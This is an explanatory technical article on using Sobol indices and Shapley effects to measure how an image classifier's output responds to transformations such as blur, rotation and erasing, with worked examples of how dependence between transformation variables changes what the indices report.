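# Sobol indices and Shapley values for measuring a neural network's sensitivity to input transformations when the transformation variables are dependent

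## What is measured when a network's input is transformed

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how changes in a model's inputs affect its output. Engineers, hydrologists and economists have long used it to find which uncertain quantities matter most in a simulation. It also applies to an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a set of classes, because the classifier is a function with inputs and an output. In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting such models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have often unknowingly reinvented older methods.

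One way to study a classifier is to blur, rotate, recolour or partly erase its input and record how the output changes. Machine-learning researchers call these transformations augmentations because they also use them to enlarge training sets. When several transformations vary at once, the analyst needs a rule for dividing the change in output among them. Sobol indices and Shapley effects are two such rules, both based on the variance of the output. They give the same answer when the transformations vary independently and their effects simply add up, but can differ a good deal otherwise.

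### From an image to one number

The analyst starts with an image and draws random values for the transformation variables, such as an angle, a blur strength, or the position of a rectangle to erase. Some may be switches, two-valued variables that decide whether a transformation is applied. A program transforms the image using these values and passes it to the network, and the analyst records one number from the result. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) writes a model's inputs as X = (X_1, …, X_d) and its output as Y = f(X). For an image classifier, X holds the d transformation variables, and f is the whole computation from their values to the recorded number, including both the image-processing code and the network.

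*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) allows each X_j to be almost any kind of input, even a whole image or sound, provided that Y is a real number with finite variance. The corner, width and height of an erased rectangle can therefore count together as one variable called "erasing". The order of the transformations can also matter, since rotating a picture and then blanking out a rectangle gives a different result from blanking it out first. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025), which applies Sobol indices and Shapley values to three image classifiers, therefore makes the order a separate variable.

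If the analyst transforms only one image, the variance of Y describes the network's response to that image alone. If the images vary, some of the variance comes from differences among them, and the list of variables needs to include something that accounts for it. Kharyuk and colleagues included the image's class and whether the image came from the training or the validation data.

The analyst must also choose the output Y, which can be the activation of a single neuron (the number that neuron passes on to later layers), the probability that the network assigns to a class, or the loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The results depend on this choice, so a finding that "the network is sensitive to blur" is incomplete without specifying the output. Suppose that blur lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90 in one picture, and from 0.10 to 0.01 in another. The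 probability falls by 0.09 both times, but the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises by about 0.1 in the first picture and by 2.3 in the second. An analysis of the loss will therefore give far more weight to pictures that the network already finds hard. An analysis of activations can differ from both, since blur might stop a neuron that responds to fine edges from activating without changing the predicted class.

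### The input distribution and the law of total variance

Variance is defined only for a random quantity, so X needs a joint probability distribution, called the input distribution. Owen and Prieur describe it as chosen by the user. In engineering, measurements such as records of a river's flow may constrain the choice. An analyst who transforms images usually has much more freedom, and the results depend heavily on the distribution he or she chooses.

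If Y is a weighted sum of independent variables, Owen and Prieur show that each one contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of Y. Suppose that rotation, drawn uniformly from −5 to +5 degrees, and brightness each account for half the variance of Y. Widening the rotation range to ±30 degrees multiplies the variance of the angle by 36 and raises rotation's share from a half to 36/37, about 97 per cent, even though the network has not changed. Every variance share depends on both the network and the input distribution, so comparing shares across studies with different ranges is risky.

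Both measures are defined using variance and conditional expectation. The variance, Var(Y), is the average squared distance of Y from its mean. The conditional expectation, E[Y | X_u], is the average of Y when the variables in some set u are known and the remaining variables, X_-u, still vary. Because the known variables are random, the conditional expectation is also random and has its own variance.

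Suppose an image transformation applies blur half the time, while brightness and rotation also vary. Let Y be the network's probability for the correct class. Y averages 0.8 without blur and 0.6 with it. Each average is 0.1 from the overall mean of 0.7, so the variance of the averages is 0.01. Y also varies within each group because of brightness and rotation. If its variance is 0.03 without blur and 0.05 with it, the average within-group variance is 0.04. The total variance, Var(Y), is then 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and knowing whether blur is on explains a fifth of it.

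That addition is an instance of the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_u]) + E[Var(Y | X_u)]

The first term is the variance that X_u explains, and the second is the average variance that remains once X_u is known. The law holds for any input distribution, dependent or not. Sobol indices are terms of this kind divided by Var(Y), and Shapley effects are averages of differences between them. Both measures can be estimated from enough evaluations of f under the right distributions, without access to the network's internals.

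### Gradients, accuracy and global sensitivity

The gradient is one of the more familiar ways to check how a network reacts to altered images. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) calls this local sensitivity, meaning the partial derivative of the output with respect to one input at a specified point. The global approach instead considers the function over the whole range of its inputs. Global methods therefore generally need a probability distribution, while local methods do not, as Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*.

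The gradient at one input and the sensitivity over a range can differ completely. For example, a network's score for "bicycle" might peak when the bicycle is upright and fall smoothly as it tilts to either side. The derivative with respect to the angle is then zero at zero degrees, which suggests no sensitivity to rotation, even though rotation may be the main reason the score varies over a range of ±30 degrees. An on/off variable has no derivative in the ordinary sense, because it takes only two values. The gradient is suited to questions about tiny changes to one particular image, but it doesn't measure sensitivity over a range.

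Testing accuracy under one transformation at a time measures the effect on a network's final answers, but its activations can change a great deal without changing those answers. Kharyuk and colleagues ran this test as a baseline on AlexNet, an early image classifier. The network ranked the correct class first for 56.3 per cent of untransformed validation images, 34.0 per cent of greyscale ones and 56.2 per cent of horizontally flipped ones. Flipping barely changed accuracy, but the researchers also found structured patterns of sensitivity to flipping in the activations of the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local features.

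One-at-a-time tests can also miss interactions between transformations. If blur does little harm to a normal image but ruins one that is already dark, testing blur on its own will miss the problem. Global measures can detect it because the transformations vary together. However, variance has no sign, so a transformation that raises the correct class's score can receive the same share as one that lowers it. An analyst who cares about harm therefore still needs the accuracy figures.

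### Two quantities called Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members according to what each adds to the possible smaller teams. To use it on a model, the analyst treats the inputs as team members and picks a value function, which gives each set of inputs a worth. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, stress that the choice of value function determines what the result means. Two choices are easy to confuse because people call both results "Shapley values".

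SHAP, a popular method for explaining machine-learning models, explains one prediction at a time. The worth of a set of inputs is roughly the output one would expect after learning their values in that case. Each input's contribution can be positive or negative, and the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 for a particular transformed picture, against an average of 0.7, SHAP might assign −0.25 to blur and +0.05 to brightness. Accounts of SHAP differ on how the expected output is defined. Francom and Nachtsheim describe it as a conditional expectation, whereas Borgonovo and colleagues trace SHAP to an average that redraws the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. The two averages are equal when the inputs are independent but can differ otherwise.

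Shapley effects, the measure of interest here, describe sensitivity over the whole input distribution. The worth of a set of variables u is the output variance it explains, Var(E[Y | X_u]). The resulting shares are never negative, and after division by Var(Y) they sum to one. A Shapley effect of 0.6 for blur means that 60 per cent of the output variance is attributed to blur. It does not show why a particular picture received a low score, or whether blur raised or lowered scores.

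Borgonovo and colleagues note that taking the variance of the conditional SHAP-style value function gives the variance-based value function used for Shapley effects. But averaging SHAP values over many inputs does not produce Shapley effects. With the conditional version, each variable's signed contributions average to exactly zero over the input distribution. SHAP values and Shapley effects can also rank variables differently. In the insurance setting that Borgonovo and colleagues discuss, the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium need not be the ones that matter most across the portfolio. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues give a separate algorithm for each in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*.

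People who apply SHAP to images usually measure the importance of pixels or regions. Here the inputs are the few variables that control the transformations, so the number of inputs, d, is small and the results are easy to interpret.

### Dependence and interaction

Dependence between two transformations is a property of the input distribution from which the analyst draws them, while interaction is a property of f and describes how the network responds to them. People often say that two transformations "depend on each other" without specifying which they mean.

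*Sobol’ Indices*, a set of lecture slides by Owen (2016), illustrates interaction with hypothetical yields for four potato varieties under three fertilizers. Replacing the second fertilizer with the third adds 46.9 kg to the yield of the first variety but only 1.8 kg to that of the third, so the effect of the fertilizer differs by variety. Fertilizer and variety interact here without being dependent, because each fertilizer is used once with each variety and knowing the fertilizer on a plot therefore doesn't help predict the variety growing there.

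For the reverse case, consider two switches, one for blur and one for erasing, in a program that never applies both. Owen and Prieur use this pattern, which allows (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but not (1,1), as the simplest distribution with a "hole". Suppose that the three allowed combinations are equally likely, that an untouched picture scores 0.9, and that each transformation lowers the score by 0.2 with no interaction between them. When blur is on, erasing must be off, and the score is 0.7. When blur is off, erasing is on half the time, and the score averages 0.8. The two conditional expectations differ by only 0.1, although blur lowers the score by 0.2, because the difference also reflects the absence of erasing whenever blur is on.

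Dependent transformations are hard to analyse because the effects of dependence and interaction are mixed. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) distinguishes "probabilistic dependence" from "structural interaction" and reports that first-order and total Sobol indices, even used together, may fail to measure sensitivity properly when either is present. According to *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026), Shapley effects allocate the combined contributions of interaction and dependence among the inputs without separating them, which is useful when the dependence is an essential part of the model. Dependence between image transformations may not meet that condition. A blur switch and an erasing switch may be dependent only because it was convenient to write the sampling code that way, whereas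 rainfall and river level are physically related.

### Origins

Variance-based sensitivity analysis splits a function into parts that depend on single variables, pairs and larger groups. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948, and Ilya Sobol' derived it differently in 1969. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, combined it with a random-sampling algorithm for measuring the influence of any group of variables, and an English version followed in 1993. In 2001, Sobol' considered the indices fairly obvious and the algorithm the main breakthrough. Art Owen introduced the Shapley value to sensitivity analysis in 2014, for independent inputs. Two years later, Song and colleagues studied Owen's measure with dependent inputs, named it the Shapley effect and proposed a sampling algorithm to make it practical to compute. Kharyuk and colleagues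 applied both measures to image transformations in 2025. They used Shapley effects when their on/off switches made the variables dependent, because the standard Sobol decomposition requires independence.

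## Sobol indices when the inputs are independent

If the analyst draws the transformation variables independently, the variance of the output is the sum of one term for each variable, one for each pair, and so on up to one for all the variables together. Each Sobol index is the sum of some of these terms, divided by the total variance.

In this example, a program blurs an image half the time. The switch g is 1 when the blur is on and 0 when it is off. The strength s is 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) with equal probability, and the program draws it independently of g, even when the blur is off. The output is Y = g × s, which could represent the number of points that a classifier's score loses. The four combinations of g and s are equally likely and give Y = 0, 0, 1 and 2. The mean of Y is 3/4, the mean of Y² is 5/4, and the variance of Y is 5/4 − 9/16 = 11/16.

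### The Hoeffding decomposition

The Hoeffding decomposition writes the function f as a sum of terms, beginning with a constant, f_0 = E[Y]. Here that is 3/4. Next comes one effect for each single variable, which is the average output at each value of that variable, minus the constant:

f_i(X_i) = E[Y | X_i] − f_0

Y averages 0 when the blur is off and 3/2 when it is on, so the effect of the switch is −3/4 or +3/4. It averages 1/2 at strength 1 and 1 at strength 2, so the effect of the strength is −1/4 or +1/4. A pair effect is whatever the two variables explain together beyond the constant and their separate effects:

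f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_0 − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j)

The same rule extends to larger sets. The effect f_u of a set u is E[Y | X_u] minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside u, including the constant. With d variables there are 2^d terms, and they add up to f. In the example there are four:

| g | s | Y | Constant | Effect of g | Effect of s | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
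| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | −3/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3/4 | −3/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | +3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3/4 | +3/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

Without the interaction term in the last column, the sum would give a loss of −1/4 or +1/4 when the blur is off, depending on a strength that the program never uses. The interaction exists because the strength matters only when the blur is on.

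The decomposition is also called functional ANOVA, from "analysis of variance". Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, traces the analysis of variance to Fisher and Mackenzie, who in 1923 divided the variance of a quantity among factors that each took a finite number of levels. Hoeffding, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, worked with functions of independent random vectors. Sobol' reached the same terms by expanding f in simple basis functions and collecting the pieces that belonged to each subset of variables.

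### Why the variances add up

With two variables, Y − f_0 = f_1 + f_2 + f_12. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

Var(Y) = E[f_1²] + E[f_2²] + E[f_12²] + 2E[f_1 f_2] + 2E[f_1 f_12] + 2E[f_2 f_12]

Every effect has mean zero, so the first three terms on the right are the variances of the effects. These variances add up to Var(Y) if the three cross terms are zero.

The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so E[f_1 f_2] = E[f_1] × E[f_2] = 0. For E[f_1 f_12], one can hold X_1 at some value and average over X_2 first. Since f_1 is then a fixed number, it is enough to show that f_12 averages to zero:

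E[f_12 | X_1] = E[Y | X_1] − f_0 − f_1(X_1) − E[f_2(X_2) | X_1]

The first three terms on the right cancel by the definition of f_1. The last term is the average of f_2 given X_1. Because X_1 and X_2 are independent, this equals the ordinary average of f_2, which is zero. The third cross term is zero for the same reason.

Two functions are orthogonal when their product averages to zero. A similar argument shows that the terms f_u are orthogonal when there are more than two variables. Of any two different sets, at least one contains a variable that the other lacks, and averaging the product of their terms over that variable first gives zero. Var(Y) is therefore the sum of V_u over all non-empty sets u, where V_u is the variance of f_u.

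In the blur example, the effect of the switch is either -3/4 or 3/4, so its variance is 9/16. The effects of the strength and the interaction each have variance 1/16. The three variances add up to the total variance, 11/16. The switch explains 9/11 of this total, the strength 1/11 and their interaction 1/11.

The example is a product of independent factors. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) describes this form as a frequent choice for test functions. For two factors with means μ_1 and μ_2 and variances σ_1² and σ_2², the variance of the product is the sum of σ_1²μ_2² from the first factor, μ_1²σ_2² from the second and σ_1²σ_2² from their interaction. The switch explains most of the variance here because its spread is multiplied by the mean strength of 3/2, while the spread of the strength is multiplied by the switch's mean of 1/2. If the program turned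 the blur on nine times in ten instead, the switch and the strength would each explain 9/19 of the variance and their interaction 1/19.

### Closed and total indices

For a single variable, one can ask how much variance it explains alone, or how much it explains including its interactions. The closed Sobol index of a set of variables u answers the first question. It is the share of variance explained by knowing the variables in u:

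S_u = Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y)

When the variables are independent, the closed index of a set u is the sum of V_v over every non-empty subset v of u, divided by Var(Y). For a single variable, it equals the first-order index, which is 9/11 for the switch and 1/11 for the strength. The closed index of the pair is 1 because g and s together determine Y.

The total Sobol index is the share of variance left, on average, when every variable outside u is known:

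T_u = E[Var(Y | X_-u)] / Var(Y)

When the inputs are independent, the total index T_u is the sum of V_v over every set v that has at least one member in u, divided by Var(Y). By the law of total variance, T_u is also 1 minus the closed index of all the other variables. The switch has a total index of 9/11 + 1/11 = 10/11, and the strength has 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11. The strength's total index can also be calculated directly. Given g, the variance of Y is 0 when the blur is off and 1/4 when it is on, since Y is then 1 or 2. The average of these variances is 1/8, and dividing it by Var(Y) = 11/16 gives 2/11.

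Papers use different names for these quantities. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) calls the closed index "the Sobol' index". *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) uses "relative Sobol index" for one piece's share of the variance, V_u/Var(Y), and "total Sobol index" for the undivided piece, V_u. The latter is different from the total index defined above, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the formula.

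Total indices also save analysts from computing every piece of variance separately. A model with ten variables has 1,023 pieces, 45 of them for pairs (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022, *sensobol*). Homma and Saltelli proposed the total index in 1996 to capture all of a variable's interactions in a single number.

First-order and total indices suit different decisions. A variable with a large first-order index is worth determining more precisely, because knowing it alone would remove much of the variance. If a variable's total index is near zero, the analyst can safely fix it at some value and ignore it. Sobol′ bounded the error from fixing variables, defined as the mean squared difference between f and the version with those variables fixed, divided by Var(Y). This error is at least the total index of the fixed variables. If one picks the fixed values at random, it is also less than three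 times that index with a probability above one half.

In the blur example, fixing the strength at 1 makes the output wrong by 1 whenever the true combination is a strong blur, which happens a quarter of the time. The error is (1/4)/(11/16) = 4/11, twice the strength's total index of 2/11. Fixing the strength at 2 gives the same error. Fixing the switch, either on or off, gives an error of 20/11, which is worse than replacing Y by its mean.

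### Why the indices do not sum to one

First-order indices leave out every interaction, so they sum to 1 minus the share of variance due to interactions. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, write out both this sum and the sum of the total indices. An interaction between two variables appears in the total index of each, and an interaction among k variables appears k times:

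Sum of first-order indices = 1 − (sum of V_u over sets of two or more variables) / Var(Y) ≤ 1

Sum of total indices = (sum of |u| × V_u over all non-empty sets) / Var(Y) ≥ 1

Here |u| is the number of variables in u. Both sums equal 1 only when there are no interactions, meaning f is a constant plus a function of each variable alone. In the blur example, the first-order indices sum to 10/11 and the total indices to 12/11.

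The gap between a variable's total and first-order indices is the share of the output variance that comes from its interactions with other variables. This gap can account for all of the variable's influence. Suppose a program has two independent switches, each on half the time, and each inverts the picture's colours when on. If both are on, the inversions cancel. A classifier gives the normal picture a score of 0.9 and the inverted one 0.5. The average score is 0.7 whether the first switch is on or off, and the same is true of the second, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1, because once one switch is known, the other determines the score.

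Sobol′ gives a similar example from chemistry. The amounts of two elements may each have a small first-order index while the index for their interaction is large, which suggests that compounds containing both elements are important. Ranking variables by first-order indices is therefore not enough when those indices sum to much less than 1.

The experiments by Bahr and colleagues show how large the gap can be for an image classifier. The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to recognise defects in photographs of welds. They then took one fixed image and varied its brightness by a factor between 0 and 2, its rotation between −30 and +30 degrees, and its tilt between −20 and +20 degrees. The output was the logit of the class probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and not just those between 0 and 1. They fitted a polynomial to 1,000 runs of the network and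 calculated the shares of variance from its coefficients. Adding up the shares that involve each variable gives the total indices:

| | Brightness | Rotation | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| Total index | 0.424 | 0.297 | 0.689 |

The first-order indices sum to 0.651, so interactions account for about 35 per cent of the variance. The largest interaction is between brightness and tilt, with an index of 0.162. The index is 0.096 for rotation and tilt, 0.030 for brightness and rotation, and 0.061 for all three together. (The paper's text gives 0.03 as the separate influence of brightness and of rotation, but its results table gives this value for their interaction.) The total indices sum to 1.41.

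The two rows of the table describe the effects of controlling different inputs in a factory. Fixing the lighting while rotation and tilt still vary would remove 17 per cent of the variance on average. Controlling rotation and tilt but not the lighting would leave 42 per cent of it. Bahr and colleagues leave open whether these figures hold for other photographs.

Their second experiment used a BMW classifier that checks whether workers have fitted the right emblem to a car. They took 100 photographs with a real camera, rotating the emblem and varying the lighting. The interaction between brightness and rotation had the largest Sobol index, at 0.403, followed by rotation alone at 0.368 and brightness alone at 0.229. The polynomial fitted these data much less well than the weld data, with a relative error of 0.23 against 0.057, so the exact ranking is less certain. Still, it would be hard to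 describe this classifier's sensitivity with only a first-order index for each transformation.

The sum of the total indices is called the mean dimension. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, explain it by treating the shares V_u/Var(Y) as probabilities. If one picks a set of variables at random with these probabilities, the mean dimension is the average size of the set. It is 12/11 for the blur example and 2 for the two colour switches.

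Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension for a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The values that the network passes to its final step had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0, so interactions among a hundred or more pixels cannot be large. Judging by Hahn and colleagues' description, the pixels were sampled independently, which is a limitation because neighbouring pixels in real digits are closely related. Independence is easier to defend for blur and brightness, because the analyst controls how they are sampled.

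### Pick-freeze sampling

The definitions seem to require a simulation inside a simulation: for each value of X_u, the analyst would run the network many times to estimate the conditional mean, and then take the variance of those means. Pick-freeze sampling avoids this. The analyst runs the network twice, keeping the variables in u frozen and picking new values for the rest. If Y and Y′ are the two outputs, then

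Var(E[Y | X_u]) = Cov(Y, Y′) = E[Y Y′] − E[Y]²

This holds because, when X_u is fixed, the two outputs are independent draws with the same mean m, so their product averages m². Averaging over all values of X_u gives E[m²], and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the variance of m. Since Y and Y′ have the same variance, the closed index is the correlation between two outputs that share only X_u. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) equivalently describes the index as the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one output from the other.

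To estimate the total index, the analyst does the reverse, holding the inputs outside u fixed and redrawing only those in u. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance, so half the average of (Y − Y′)² is E[Var(Y | X_-u)], the numerator of the total index. The analyst can do both calculations without computing the effects f_u. Owen compares this to tomography because the analyst learns about the function's internal structure from averages of products of its outputs.

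In practice, the analyst fills two tables, A and B, with independent random values. Each row is one setting of all the transformation variables, and each column is one variable. For every variable i, the analyst also makes a copy of A in which column i comes from B. A row of this copy differs from the same row of A only in variable i, so the two outputs serve to estimate the total index. It shares only variable i with the same row of B, which is what the first-order index needs. For the blur example, one row might look like this:

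| Row from | g | s | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, with g taken from B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, with s taken from B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the switch changes the output from 2 to 0, and half the squared difference is 2. Swapping the strength changes the output from 2 to 1, and half the squared difference is 1/2. Over many rows, these two quantities average 5/8 and 1/8. Dividing them by the output variance, 11/16, gives the total indices, 10/11 and 2/11.

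For the first-order index of variable i, Puy and colleagues by default use a formula that, for each row, subtracts the output of the row of A from the output of the swapped row and multiplies the difference by the output of the row of B. The swapped row shares variable i with the row of B, while the row of A shares nothing with it. The product of the B and swapped outputs therefore averages Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Y]², the product of the B and A outputs averages E[Y]², and the difference is the explained variance. For the switch this is 9/8 − 9/16 = 9/16. Both kinds of index use the same runs of the network, which reduces the number of runs needed.

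Small closed indices can be hard to estimate accurately. Zhang and Chen point out that the usual estimator subtracts two numbers that may be almost equal. Suppose that the network's probability for the correct class averages 0.9, and that rotation explains a variance of 0.0001. The estimator then computes 0.0001 as the difference between 0.8101 and 0.81, and an error of 0.1% in either number would be about eight times as large as that difference. Sobol′ suggested first subtracting a rough guess of the mean from every output. In 2013, Owen proposed an estimator that multiplies two differences between outputs. It uses four sets of inputs instead of two and works particularly well for indices below about 0.1.

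### Where independence is used

This account relies on independence in three places, and each fails in a different way without it. One is the orthogonality of the effects. The cross terms vanished because X_1 gave no information about X_2. If the inputs are dependent, E[f_2(X_2) | X_1] need not be zero, and the variances of the effects need not add up to the variance of the output.

Independence also allows the indices to be read as shares of variance. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes V_u/Var(Y) as the percentage of the output variance due to each subset of independent inputs. Closed and total indices can still be calculated from their definitions when the inputs are dependent, and Hahn and colleagues note that the closed index still measures explained variance and the total index remaining variance. But the indices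 are no longer sums of separate pieces. Cho and Joseph give the extreme case of a sum of two perfectly correlated variables, where both total indices are zero because knowing either variable determines the other. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) cautions that using the ordinary formulas with dependent inputs can lead to a wrong interpretation.

Pick-freeze sampling also relies on independence. Its proof requires the redrawn variables to follow their distribution given the frozen ones. If the variables are independent, this is the same as their ordinary distribution, so the redrawn values can come from a column of B. But if they are dependent, a swapped row can contain a combination that the input distribution never produces. For example, the earlier program never both blurs and erases a picture, but swapping one column can turn both switches on. The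 network still returns a number for such a picture, so the error can go unnoticed.

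## How transformation variables become dependent and what Sobol indices then report

Transformation variables can become dependent either because the program that alters the pictures makes them so or because the analyst copies the dependence from real photographs. In both cases, a variable's first-order Sobol index can exceed its total index.

### Switches with strengths

For their Sobol indices, Kharyuk and colleagues applied every transformation in a set to every picture, with independent strengths. Combining too many transformations can produce pictures that no longer represent the original data, so for their Shapley values they gave each transformation a switch. They drew a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and turned the transformation on only if the number exceeded a threshold. They then drew the transformation's strength from the usual range if it was on, or set the strength to a default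 that leaves the picture unchanged if it was off.

Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab model. The spike is the probability concentrated at the default value, and the slab is the probability spread over the usual range. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the rotation angle would be exactly 0 for half the pictures and anywhere between −10 and 10 degrees for the rest.

The switch and the strength are then strongly dependent. A rotation angle of 3 degrees means that rotation is on, and an angle of exactly 0 means that it is off, because a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0. Kharyuk and colleagues draw each transformation's pair independently of the others, so the rotation switch gives no information about blur.

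### Caps and shared settings

Programs that enlarge training sets often limit how many transformations they combine. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that picks N transformations from a list of 14, with equal probability and with repeats allowed. The paper uses N = 2 to train the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rotation and a change in contrast each have a 27/196 chance, or about 14 per cent, of being among the two picks. But if rotation is among them, the chance of a contrast change falls to 2/27, or about 7 per cent, because rotation takes up at least one of the two picks.

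Some programs allow only one transformation per picture, so when the on/off variable for one transformation is on, all the others must be off. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) reports a finding by Müller and Hutter that using one transformation can work better than combining several, if its strength is drawn from a wider range. An analyst who wants to study a network on pictures like those in its training data would have to accept such limits.

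A shared severity setting has the opposite effect, making strengths rise and fall together. RandAugment uses one magnitude, M, for all its transformations. In the main version M is constant, so it creates no dependence. Cubuk and colleagues also tested a version that draws M at random between two values, and it was about as accurate (97.3 per cent against 97.2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures). When M is random, you can work out how strong the shear would be from the strength of the rotation.

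*Optimizing Data Augmentation Policy Through Random Unidimensional Search* (2021) uses a single number r, between 0 and 1, to set both the magnitude and the number of transformations. If the maximum is ten, r = 0.25 means two transformations half the time and three the other half. If an analyst varied r from picture to picture to cover mild and severe cases, the pictures with the most transformations would also have the strongest ones.

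### Geometric limits and discarded pictures

An erased rectangle has to fit in the image, which can make its size and position dependent. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) randomly draw an area, a ratio of height to width, and a corner. If the rectangle would extend past the edge of the image, the program redraws all three. A rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image fits only if its upper-left corner falls in the upper-left quarter, so the program rejects three out of four such rectangles. It rejects only 36 per cent of rectangles a fifth as wide and a fifth as high. Large rectangles are therefore rarer among those erased than among those drawn, and they have fewer possible positions than small ones.

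An analyst can keep a rectangle's size and position independent by letting it overhang the edge of the image. According to *Survey* (2021), a review of methods that mix or delete parts of images, a similar method called Cutout does not keep its erased regions inside the image. Kharyuk and colleagues also drew the centre and size of their rectangles independently, from ranges wide enough for some to overhang. If the program cuts off whatever falls outside the image, size and position remain independent, but the area erased also depends on position. The image edge then causes an interaction between size and position in the response, rather than dependence between the variables themselves.

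*Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah, 2016) studies constraints of this kind in general. Conservation laws, costs, quality requirements and a minimum value for the output can all rule out some combinations of inputs. An analyst who kept only the pictures that a classifier still recognised would therefore create dependence without intending to. Among the remaining pictures, the very dark ones would tend to have little blur, even if the program had sampled darkness and blur independently.

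An equation that the inputs must satisfy can also make them dependent. Weidensager (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis on the Sphere and a Spherical ANOVA Decomposition*, considers functions of a point on a sphere. The squares of the point's coordinates add up to a constant, so the coordinates cannot vary independently. The same would be true if an analyst lit an object from random directions and described each direction by three coordinates.

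### Conditions that occur together in photographs

Darkness, noise and blur often occur together in real photographs. *DarkDeblur* (2025) explains that cameras need longer exposures in poor light, which makes motion blur more likely, and that sensor noise is also worst in these conditions. *Fast Low-light Enhancement and Deblurring for 3D Dark Scenes* (2026) finds that methods designed for only darkness or only blur don't account for their combined effects.

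Programs that imitate night photographs reproduce some of this dependence. *NightIQA* (2026), a dataset for assessing the quality of night-time pictures, has an "underexposure" distortion that darkens a picture and adds noise. *When Extreme Darkness Meets Motion Blur* (2026) describes a simulation of handheld photography in very low light. The simulation blurs the picture and then adds noise.

Here the analyst has a reason to keep the dependence, because varying darkness, noise and blur independently would produce many bright pictures with heavy noise, which a camera would seldom take in daylight. But the dependence makes it hard to tell how much each condition contributes to a network's loss of accuracy at night.

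### Order

Dependence concerns only how the program draws the variables, so they can be independent even though the order of rotation and erasing affects the output. Kharyuk and colleagues chose uniformly at random among the possible orders, without regard to the other variables, and all the variables in their first design remained independent. The order can still have a large Sobol index, alone or through interactions. It would depend on another variable only if the program's choice of order varied with that variable, for example if it always erased first when the angle was large. In a program that always blurs before adding noise, the order is constant and contributes no variance.

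### The blur example with a recorded zero

In the earlier blur example, the program drew a strength of 1 or 2 even when the blur was off. Suppose it now records 0 in those cases, as in the spike-and-slab model. The network receives the same pictures with the same probabilities, and the output Y = g × s still has a variance of 11/16. But only three combinations of switch and strength remain: (0, 0) half the time, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) a quarter of the time each.

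Y still averages 0 when the blur is off and 3/2 when it is on. The variance of these averages is 9/16, so the switch keeps its first-order index of 9/11. But the recorded strength now always equals Y, so it explains all of Y's variance, and its first-order index rises from 1/11 to 1.

A variable's total index is the average share of Y's variance that remains once the other variable is known. No variance remains once the strength is known, so the total index of the switch is 0. Once the switch is known, Y has no variance when the blur is off and a variance of 1/4 when it is on. The average is 1/8, so the total index of the strength is still 2/11.

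| | First-order, independent | Total, independent | First-order, recorded zero | Total, recorded zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 9/11 | 10/11 | 9/11 | 0 |
| Strength | 1/11 | 2/11 | 1 | 2/11 |
| Sum | 10/11 | 12/11 | 20/11 | 2/11 |

Under dependence, the first-order indices can sum to more than 1 and the total indices to less than 1, as *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes, and both happen here.

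Each index still has a definite meaning. The switch's first-order index means that learning whether the blur is on removes 9/11 of the variance on average. The strength's first-order index of 1 means that the recorded strength predicts the output perfectly. It doesn't mean that the difference between weak and strong blur causes all the variance, because the recorded strength also shows whether there is any blur. The strength's total index measures the effect of that difference, which is the 2/11 of the variance that remains when one knows the switch but not the strength.

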